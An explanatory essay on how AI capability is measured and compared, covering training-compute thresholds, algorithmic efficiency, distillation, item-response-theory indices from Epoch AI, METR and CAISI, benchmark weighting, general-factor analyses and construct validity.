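Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability, developers can quantify it, and outsiders can in principle verify it. Developers can also estimate compute before training, whereas they can't run a benchmark until the model exists. The hardware formula in the European Commission's guidelines accepts expected as well as actual values for chips, running time and utilisation, so a developer can estimate from its plans whether a training run will cross the threshold.

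Solid evidence links training compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows. On the paper's fitted curve, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, if the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. Loss is an imperfect measure of ability, though, because a small change in average loss can accompany a large change in whether a model solves a given task.

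In the Llama 3 family, scores rose with training compute, but not in proportion to it. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, each trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so their training compute was about 7 × 10²³, 6 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, they scored 69.4%, 83.6% and 87.3%. The first increase in compute, about ninefold, added 14 points, while the second, about sixfold, added less than 4. Part of the slowdown comes from the test's ceiling of 100%, which is another reason compute ratios don't translate into score ratios.

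Logs and cloud bills provide a check on the reported total. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP should have records that fit about 52 days on its 5,000 chips. If they show 80 days at the same utilisation, the hardware total is 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer has to explain the difference. The reason may be innocent, such as abandoned experiments, which the Commission excludes from the total.

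These records are mostly private, and public evidence is becoming scarcer. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled data on 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026. Training compute estimates existed for all 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, but were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that the model completes half the time. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a METR time horizon and a compute estimate. The sample does not cover every system, but it includes many that a buyer would want to compare. Because regulators can demand compute figures, they can use compute as a common unit long before the public can.

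### The case against compute as a measure of capability

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to fail. Her examples include Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that performed worse than the smallest Llama 3 model, released a year later. Falcon had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the smaller model's total.

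A FLOP total also doesn't show how a developer used the compute. The Commission's Model G, with 2.6 billion parameters, was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion training tokens. Training it once on 10 trillion different tokens would produce the same FLOP total, although a model usually learns more from new text than from the hundredth repetition of old text.

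A model trained with less compute can outscore one trained with more, even when the same company released both in the same year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI published neither total, so Epoch AI inferred this from indirect evidence. Its explanation is that OpenAI got better returns from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from training a larger model on more text. At launch, OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 38.0% for GPT-4.5 and 74.9% for GPT-5. The test conditions may have differed, but this 36.9-point gap is larger than the 22-point gap between o3-mini's results in two harnesses.

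If Epoch AI is right, ranking these two models by compute would have put them in the wrong order. This is a serious problem for a capability ranking but a smaller one for Heim and Koessler, who recommend compute only as an initial filter. Both models were probably above 10²⁵, so the EU threshold would probably have flagged both for closer examination. Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and they oppose using it alone to choose safeguards. They disagree with Hooker about whether an imperfect filter is worth having. Hooker recommends thresholds that move with the technology and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. The additional measures would help with efficient models, but any that depend on testing would be available only after training.

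### How fast a fixed amount of compute buys more

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same performance with less compute, which makes compute totals from different years hard to compare. Estimates of how quickly this happens vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving every 16 months. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 times a year in his 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

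Over three years, the interval from a single paper produces a 25-fold spread in the compute needed for the same performance. Performance that required 10²⁵ FLOP at the start would later require 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a halving time of 14 months, 4.4 × 10²³ with 8 months, and 6.8 × 10²² with 5 months. The last figure is below the Commission's 10²³ criterion for a general-purpose model.

Even better data may not produce a single rate for converting old FLOP into new ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual innovations from small models and measured the loss of efficiency, they could account for a factor of less than 10, and a survey of other innovations added another factor of less than 10. Most of the remainder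 came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over the older design grew with the amount of compute. A small model and a large one therefore need different conversion factors for the same pair of years.

This weakens the idea of "effective compute", which adjusts raw FLOP for efficiency. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy used a fourfold increase in effective compute as one trigger for new tests. A company can apply such a rule to its own models because it knows what it changed between them. But if competitors used effective compute as a shared unit, each would have to reveal its training methods or accept someone else's estimate of how much those methods improve efficiency.

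Efficiency gains also mean that a legal threshold has to change, but the direction depends on its aim. A threshold meant to catch every model above a certain level of ability has to fall as developers need less compute to reach that level. One meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise as more companies can afford 10²⁵ FLOP. France and Germany's proposal serves the second aim, but a model that was worrying in 2023 doesn't become safer because many others have caught up with it.

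### Ability that the count misses

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "parent". Suppose the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model is the parent and generates 5 trillion tokens for a student with 10 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the student takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the student's total is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the text is private and 3 × 10²³ FLOP if it is public. Neither total includes the 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to develop the parent. The developer would have to include that compute if it built the student from the parent's parameters.

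To test how much a student model can gain from a larger teacher, DeepSeek compared two versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model on a US high-school mathematics competition (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The version trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%, while the version trained on 800,000 examples, most of them written by the much larger R1, scored 72.6%. If those examples averaged 5,000 tokens (an assumption for illustration), one pass through them would take less than 10²¹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used in the model's original training.

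Including the parent's compute would create a different error, because even a small, weak student would be assigned at least the parent's total. A model that runs on a phone could then exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's exclusion of that compute is defensible for deciding whom to regulate, but it makes the figure a poor guide to what a distilled model can do.

Training compute also excludes computation done after training. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as giving a model tools or having it choose among several answers. Most of them improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores differed widely across harnesses and reasoning settings, although its training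 compute was the same in all of them.

### What compute can and cannot compare

A regulator can use compute to determine which of two training runs was larger, if both developers followed the same counting rule and the difference exceeds the permitted error. With a 30% margin on each report, one total has to be about 1.9 times the other before the order is certain. This is tolerable because training compute varies between models by factors of ten or more. Within one family of models trained by the same methods, higher compute is also a good reason to expect higher ability.

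Training compute cannot show which model is more capable, or by how much, when the models come from different companies or years or were trained with different methods. It also cannot show that a model below a compute threshold is harmless. The FLOP is a sound unit of computation, but it does not measure what a model can do. It remains useful for deciding which models to test before their abilities are known.

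A common reporting format would be more informative than a single total. Developers could separately report the compute used for initial training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, state which counting rule they used, and disclose any parent model along with its own total. Readers could then see that the hypothetical run used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for initial training and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, and work out where it falls under either of the Commission's definitions.

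## Can many test results be combined into one capability scale?

A benchmark score describes performance on one test, and training compute does not measure performance at all. Schools have a similar problem when students take exams of different difficulty but need comparable marks. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, uses the same set of results to estimate both how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. Epoch AI, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, all publish capability figures based on this method or a closely related one.

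### From success rates to abilities

In the Rasch model, used earlier for models A and B, the log odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. A more flexible version multiplies that difference by a slope:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With a slope of 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. The slope determines how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones. With a slope of 2, the same model's chances at difficulties 0 and 2 are 88% and 12%.

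An analyst estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes from a table of test results, using a computer to search for the values whose predictions come closest to those results.

### Linking models that took different tests

The table can have gaps, as in this invented case:

| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 73% | not taken |
| Model Q | 88% | 27% |
| Model R | not taken | 50% |

Suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and the analyst sets X's difficulty at 0. P's score then implies an ability of 1, and Q's score implies an ability of 2. Since Q scores 27% on Y, Y's difficulty must be 3. R scores 50% on Y, so its ability is also 3. This puts R two units above P, although they never took the same test, and the formula predicts that R would score 95% on X.

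The whole comparison depends on Q. If a badly configured harness had cut Q's score on Y from 27% to 12%, Y's difficulty and R's ability would both be estimated at 4, even though R's result hadn't changed. The analyst also had to assume Y's slope, because it can't be estimated from Q alone. A reliable link between tests requires several shared models with different abilities.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or about a fifth. They treated each benchmark as one large question with its own difficulty and slope, because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs under consistent conditions, and others came from outside sources with varying harnesses. The formula has no term for the harness, so any boost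 from a better one raises the model's estimated capability.

The paper is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A capability index is a single score estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks, and the ECI now uses 41. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, funded the paper and employs two of its five authors, but Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product.

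A lead on the ECI doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in tasks solved, because benchmarks differ in slope, which is how sharply success rises with ECI. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the older ARC-AGI grid puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model that moves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Those ten points multiply the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

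### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

As with models A and B, adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. Neither does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. The results therefore cannot determine where zero lies or how large a unit is, so whoever builds the scale has to choose both.

Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an early test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is 1.66 times as much. For the index, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Converting the paper's estimates to that scale, using its figure of 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gives GPT-4 a score of 125 and reduces the ratio to 1.2. The ratio depends on the values chosen to fix the scale, so neither figure measures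 how many times more capable GPT-5 is.

The ratio between two gaps is the same under either labelling. For example, the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is always 1.25 times the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses a similar comparison to show how far academic studies trail the best available models. The median paper tested models 10.45 ECI points below the leader at the time, which *Frontier Lag* describes as about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

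Such comparisons assume that the steps of the scale are equal. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But whether the steps are equal depends on the shape of the curve, and Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fit the data as well as the logistic curve. The choice of curve matters most for very high and very low scores. The straight line makes the step from 90% to 99% the same size as the step from 50% to 59%, while the logistic curve makes it more than six times as large.

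### Human working time as the measure of difficulty

An ECI of 150 gives a buyer little idea of what a model can do. METR's time horizon is easier to picture because it uses the time a skilled person needs for a task instead of the task's estimated difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. For that paper, METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on two task collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. The models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

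METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the last step. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from human working time, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The fit uses the logarithm of time, so every doubling of task length counts as an equal step:

log odds of success = slope × log₂(50% horizon / task length)

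If a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and its log odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, an 8-hour task has log odds of −0.6, or a 35% chance of success. For a 2-hour task, the chance is 65%. An 80% chance corresponds to log odds of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, which is 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings below the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 4 hours divided by 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. A buyer who needs 99% reliability could use the model only for tasks of little more than a minute, if the curve holds for tasks that short.

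Minutes, like FLOP, have a true zero, so one model's time horizon can be twice another's. But the ratio applies only at the stated success rate. Suppose a second model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a steeper slope of 1.2. The first model's horizon is twice as long at 50%, but at 80% the second model's is longer, at 54 minutes against 48. A standard based on time horizons would have to fix the success rate as well as the tasks.

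The human times are uncertain, and random errors in them flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon. For the strongest models, which succeed on most of the tasks, the flattening also raises the 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this could lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% is possible. The 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%. In the example, these central estimates would change the 50% horizon from 4 hours to 2.8 hours and the 80% horizon from 48 minutes to 58 minutes.

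METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's scale agree fairly well, although they are built differently. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is some evidence that both measures track the same broad progress. It is much weaker evidence that they rank models of similar capability the same way, because any two measures that rise with each generation of models will correlate across several generations.

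### How large the margin of error should be

A score's margin of error depends on what the score is meant to measure. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, or performance on all the similar questions the test could have included.

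The earlier model that solves the same 400 of 500 tasks on every run has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80% and a generalised accuracy of 80%, give or take about 3.5 points.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on the benchmarks BIG-Bench Hard, Global-MMLU Lite and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They analysed the answers with generalised linear mixed models, which are related to item response theory. This method estimates each language model's ability and treats the questions, which each have their own difficulty, as random draws from a larger pool.

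The estimated accuracies hardly changed, but the confidence intervals did. According to NIST's summary, which uses GPQA-Diamond as its example, the usual standard-error formula gives intervals that are much too wide for benchmark accuracy. For generalised accuracy, the usual intervals are valid but wider than necessary. Running each question several times narrows them, and the mixed model narrows them further but requires extra assumptions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Two developers could therefore publish the same pair of scores and disagree in good faith about whether one model is ahead, unless a reporting standard required them to state which kind of accuracy they meant.

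The analysis also found that the question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. These labels are a cruder measure than METR's timings, and NIST notes that they may be wrong even for people. Still, a task that takes a person longer is not necessarily harder for a model.

### How CAISI combines results

CAISI uses item response theory to estimate how far Chinese models are behind American ones. For its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It works with individual questions instead of benchmark averages and gives every question the same slope, which makes its formula the Rasch model. It sets the weights in advance, giving equal weight to each of five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics)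 and to each benchmark within a field. CAISI runs all models in the same agent harness with fixed token budgets.

CAISI converts the abilities into points like those of the Elo ratings used in chess, so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 received 1260 points, Claude Opus 4.6 received 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro received 800, each with a margin of about 28. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%. Unlike an ECI lead, a given lead in points has the same effect on the odds of success on every task, but only because CAISI assumes that every question separates strong and weak models equally sharply. CAISI says it chose this version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance.

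Politicians and journalists are more likely to repeat the lag in months than the gap in points. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the leading US models. It calculates such figures by comparing the model's estimated ability with that of earlier US models, then using those models' release dates. The lag therefore also depends on how quickly US developers improved their models and when they released them.

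Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) fitted one scale for overall ability and a separate one for cybersecurity. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, on overall ability, and Opus 4.6, which was about four months older, on cybersecurity. The next section discusses whether a single dimension is enough.

### How much the choice of tasks matters

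The choice of benchmarks can change the conclusion even when nobody disputes the scores. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about 2 months old. On CAISI's set, it performed like GPT-5, which was about 8 months old. CAISI's figure is more credible because its set included tests whose questions are not public and CAISI committed to the set before seeing the results, but the figure still depends on which tests CAISI chose.

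A combined score also depends on how its benchmarks are weighted. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning benchmark among the nine whose results CAISI tabulated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the fit included no other abstract-reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-2 had a fifth of the total weight, three times as much as any of the three mathematics tests. Epoch AI's index has no preset weights, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts a benchmark double if someone splits it into two similar halves and enters them separately, even though the answers are the same.

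Their scale is fairly robust for broad trends. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and measured each time how fast the leading models were improving. The median was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 from the full data, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared estimates from benchmarks that major developers report with estimates from benchmarks those developers don't report. Models scored 0.12 units higher on average with the first set, or about two and a half months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This supports using the scale to compare generations of models. But the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, so a shift of 0.12 between sets of benchmarks could easily reorder them.

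Time horizons depend far more on the kind of task. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. A model with a 4-hour horizon in software might then have a horizon of only 2 to 6 minutes on those tasks. The method can also fail completely. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. If price is a fair guide to the hours a job takes, success rates don't fall as jobs get longer, so a time horizon can't be calculated.

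### Old scores change when the scale is updated

Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results change the estimated benchmark difficulties and can slightly shift a model's ECI even though nobody has retested it. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the two anchor models. A rule that applied extra safeguards above an ECI of 149 could therefore start or stop applying to a model released a year earlier because of results from other companies' models. A threshold of exactly 150 would be easier to interpret because, as long as the anchors stay the same, it means "at least as capable as GPT-5 on these benchmarks".

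In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The estimated horizons changed too, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. Costa compared seven models measured on both versions and found that the gaps between them had widened, so readers can't convert old figures into new ones by multiplying them all by the same factor. A model with twice the horizon of another on the old version had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only seven models, and its interval runs from about 2.03 to 2.6. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in the spacing would require about 31 models tested on both versions.

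CAISI's set of benchmarks also changed, from 16 in May to 15 in July. The July results table no longer includes ARC-AGI-2, but it adds ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The two reports' scores are therefore on different scales, although in both a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten.

A scale still needs revision, because without harder tasks it soon stops distinguishing the best models. A legal standard could account for revisions by attaching a version number to every score and retesting a fixed panel of older models with widely different abilities whenever the tasks change.

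### Where each scale stops working

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model solves 70% of 16-hour tasks and the suite has almost nothing longer, its 50% horizon lies beyond the data, and the slope in the formula determines how far. A slope of 0.9 per doubling puts the horizon at about 31 hours, and a slope of 0.4 puts it at about 69. METR can say with some confidence that such a model's horizon exceeds 16 hours. That is enough to show that the model passes a threshold of 16 hours or less, but not to rank two models whose horizons both exceed 16 hours.

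Having too few tasks can be a problem well below that limit. The critical essay *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range from 1 to 4 hours, where the leading models of 2025 stood, so each task made up about 7% of the evidence in that range. METR itself says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Epoch AI's index (ECI) has no maximum in principle, but it loses precision as benchmarks approach saturation. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 0.2 ECI points, while a rise from 99% to 99.9% corresponds to 11, even though one or two faulty questions could account for the second rise. Epoch AI also includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. An extremely capable model could score above 90% on nearly everything and have no ECI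 until someone built harder benchmarks. New benchmarks would also take time to help, because Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, on which few models have yet done well.

In CAISI's July results, mathematics had already reached this point. The five models in the table scored between 95% and 100% on all three tests. On one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0% and GLM-5.2 scored 97.8%, although Mythos Preview was far ahead on the cybersecurity and software tests. On another, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly. Its best-fitting ability based on that test alone would be infinite, so its place on the scale has to come from the other benchmarks.

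### How many scores exist before release

A new model has the fewest test results just when they are needed for a release decision. In July 2026, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, after its release but before anyone could download its parameters. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the model's hosting limited which tests they could run. Kimi K3's combined cybersecurity score came only from ExploitBench's 41 tasks, so its interval was wider than those of the other models. The score has the same units as theirs but covers only one part of cybersecurity.

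Before release, the developer may be the only one with enough results to calculate an ECI. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering scores. It reduces this problem by using its own tests and independent leaderboards, but these usually cover a model only after release. A developer can also run the same calculation on tests that nobody else has. *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the organisation, describes an internal version of the index at Anthropic that relies mostly on private benchmarks, but it cautions that the internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. If a regulator required "an ECI" without specifying the benchmarks, each developer could report a similar-looking number on its own scale.

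## Does a common scale suit capabilities that are many-sided or disputed?

Epoch AI and CAISI both combine many test results into one number, which makes sense only if the tests share something worth measuring. Coding skill has several measurable parts, such as writing new programs and repairing old ones. Combining them is difficult, but better statistics can help. "General intelligence" and "dangerous biological capability" are harder to put on a common scale because people disagree about what the terms mean, and statistics cannot settle that disagreement.

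### How weights decide a ranking

Suppose two models, A and B, take two coding tests. A scores 90 for writing programs and 50 for fixing bugs, while B scores 70 and 68. With equal weights, A leads by 70 to 69. If writing counts for 40% and fixing bugs for 60%, B leads by 68.8 to 66. B leads whenever writing counts for less than about 47%.

Both sets of weights are legitimate. A company building new products might prefer A, and a bank with thirty years of software to maintain might prefer B. More testing would make the four scores more precise, but it wouldn't show which weights to use, because that depends on the work the buyer has in mind.

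The ranking also depends on the formula used to combine the scores. An ordinary average lets a very good result make up for a poor one. A geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, penalises uneven results and puts B ahead by 69.0 to 67.1 even with equal weights. For a job that needs both skills, a buyer might compare only the weaker scores, 50 for A and 68 for B.

A standard that requires a combined score could also require the separate scores and the weights at which two models would swap ranks. If one model scored higher on every test, it would rank first under any weights, so there would be no need to agree on them.

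### How much of the difference one factor explains

Weights matter less if the same models do well on every test. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor, g, explained this. Researchers now look for a similar pattern in AI models, often with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most, and the share of the total variation it captures. If five tests were unrelated, that share would be about 20%, or somewhat more in a small sample.

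Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 90% of the variation in scores among 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge. The figure is typically 40 to 60% in human test batteries. Larger samples of AI models give lower but still high figures. Krakauer cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac that found 66%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the largest sample, 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks, and found that one factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks had in common, which excludes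 variation specific to a single task.

When one factor explains this much of the variation in scores, it reliably predicts which of two models will do better on a given test only if the models are far apart on that factor. Suppose one factor explains 75% of the variation on every test and scores follow a bell curve. A model two standard deviations ahead of another on the factor would score higher on any given test about 99% of the time. A model 0.3 standard deviations ahead would score higher only about 64% of the time. A buyer choosing between close rivals therefore needs results for the specific task.

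Some of the pattern comes from mixing old and new models, which Epoch AI points out differ on almost any task. When Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement over time from each benchmark, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Model size has a similar effect. When Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Most of the general factor remained after each adjustment.

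### Signs of a second factor

The evidence for further factors is weaker. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* found up to three components larger than random data would produce. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a second of borderline significance. Models that score high on the second component are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics.

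In the largest sample, the number of important factors depended on the statistical method. Kearns replaced the usual straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve and added model size as an influence on ability. The analysis then found three important factors instead of a single dominant one, and they explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets the original factor as largely a stand-in for size. However, a version with the curve but without size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to account for most of the change.

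Krakauer also looked for specialised abilities by removing the general factor and examining what remained. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24. The arithmetic alone could produce this result, so it is weak evidence that models gain one skill at the expense of another. The general factor in this study is close to a plain average of five scores. Subtracting an average from five scores forces the remainders to sum to about zero, which produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

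Among the remainders, competition mathematics was paired with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding. But the link between mathematics and science fell from 0.92 among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 0.13 among those released in the following six months. Each period had so few models that the drop could be real or due to chance.

### Why the pattern may not last

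A general factor describes a particular set of models and tests. Most current models have similar designs and train on overlapping internet text, and their developers try to improve them at many things at once. If developers began to specialise, the correlations between test scores could weaken. For example, a company that removed biology from its training data might produce a model with a high general score and little knowledge of biology.

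There are hints that this has begun. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later models, which included the first ones trained to reason at length. Krakauer concludes that AI capability is spreading into more dimensions, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Four models with unrelated scores on four tests would give a first component of roughly 60% on average, so the 64% figure is almost no evidence of a change. Saturation may also contribute to the decline, since scores crowded near 100% differ mostly by noise.

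The method also detects only differences between models. If every model in a sample lacks some ability, that ability adds nothing to the variation, and the general factor looks no weaker. METR's much shorter time horizons for operating a computer by sight suggest that such a gap can be large.

Even a strong general factor can hide the ability a regulator cares about. On CAISI's separate scales, GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag behind US models in cybersecurity than in overall ability, so using the overall score in a rule about cyberattacks would have understated how close GLM-5.2 was to US models in cybersecurity.

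### From a disputed concept to a score

Anyone measuring "dangerous biological capability" first has to decide what it means. Suppose one model correctly answers 95% of the questions on a virology exam but raises a novice's chance of completing a laboratory procedure only from 10% to 11%, while another answers 80% and raises that chance to 20%. Even if all these figures are accurate, the ranking depends on the definition. The first model is more dangerous if the term means expert knowledge, and the second if it means practical help to a novice.

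Wallach and colleagues separate such decisions into four levels, which they adapt from a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept contains everything people mean by a term. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to something observable. The instrument is the set of tasks, scoring rules and formulas that applies the definition, and the measurement is the resulting figure. Krakauer's study of "general intelligence" can be laid out this way:

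| Level | General intelligence in Krakauer's study |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Versatility, reasoning, learning, human-like breadth and whatever else people mean by the term |
| Systematised concept | A tendency for scores on different tests to rise and fall together |
| Instrument | Five benchmarks, combined by principal component analysis and rescaled from 0 to 100 |
| Measurement | Llama 2 70B Chat scores 0, GPT-4 58, GPT-4o 86 and o1-preview 100 |

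A score of 100 means only that o1-preview ranked highest of these 19 models, not that it has complete general intelligence. If a new model scored 25% further above Llama 2 than o1-preview did, the new model would be scored 100 and GPT-4 would drop from 58 to 46.

Other definitions would lead to different tests. Krakauer describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to define artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To apply it, testers would need results from well-educated adults, which Krakauer's scale doesn't use. François Chollet of ARC Prize has argued that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data. On his view, testers would have to account for how much practice a model had already had. A model could do well by one of these definitions and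 badly by another, even if testers used the same harness for every model.

Separating the levels lets critics say which one they object to. Someone who thinks that intelligence is the speed of learning objects to the definition, while someone who finds wrong answers in one of the five benchmarks objects to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often jump from a broad concept to a test, which leaves the definition implicit in technical choices. If developers wrote the definition down, biosecurity specialists could challenge it without reading any evaluation code.

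The familiar benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath both test mathematical reasoning, but Wallach and colleagues note that MATH's designers started from "problem-solving abilities" and FrontierMath's from AI's potential contribution to mathematical research. Testers can also mark only the final answer or check every step. Two developers that both claim strong "mathematical reasoning" may therefore mean different things by it.

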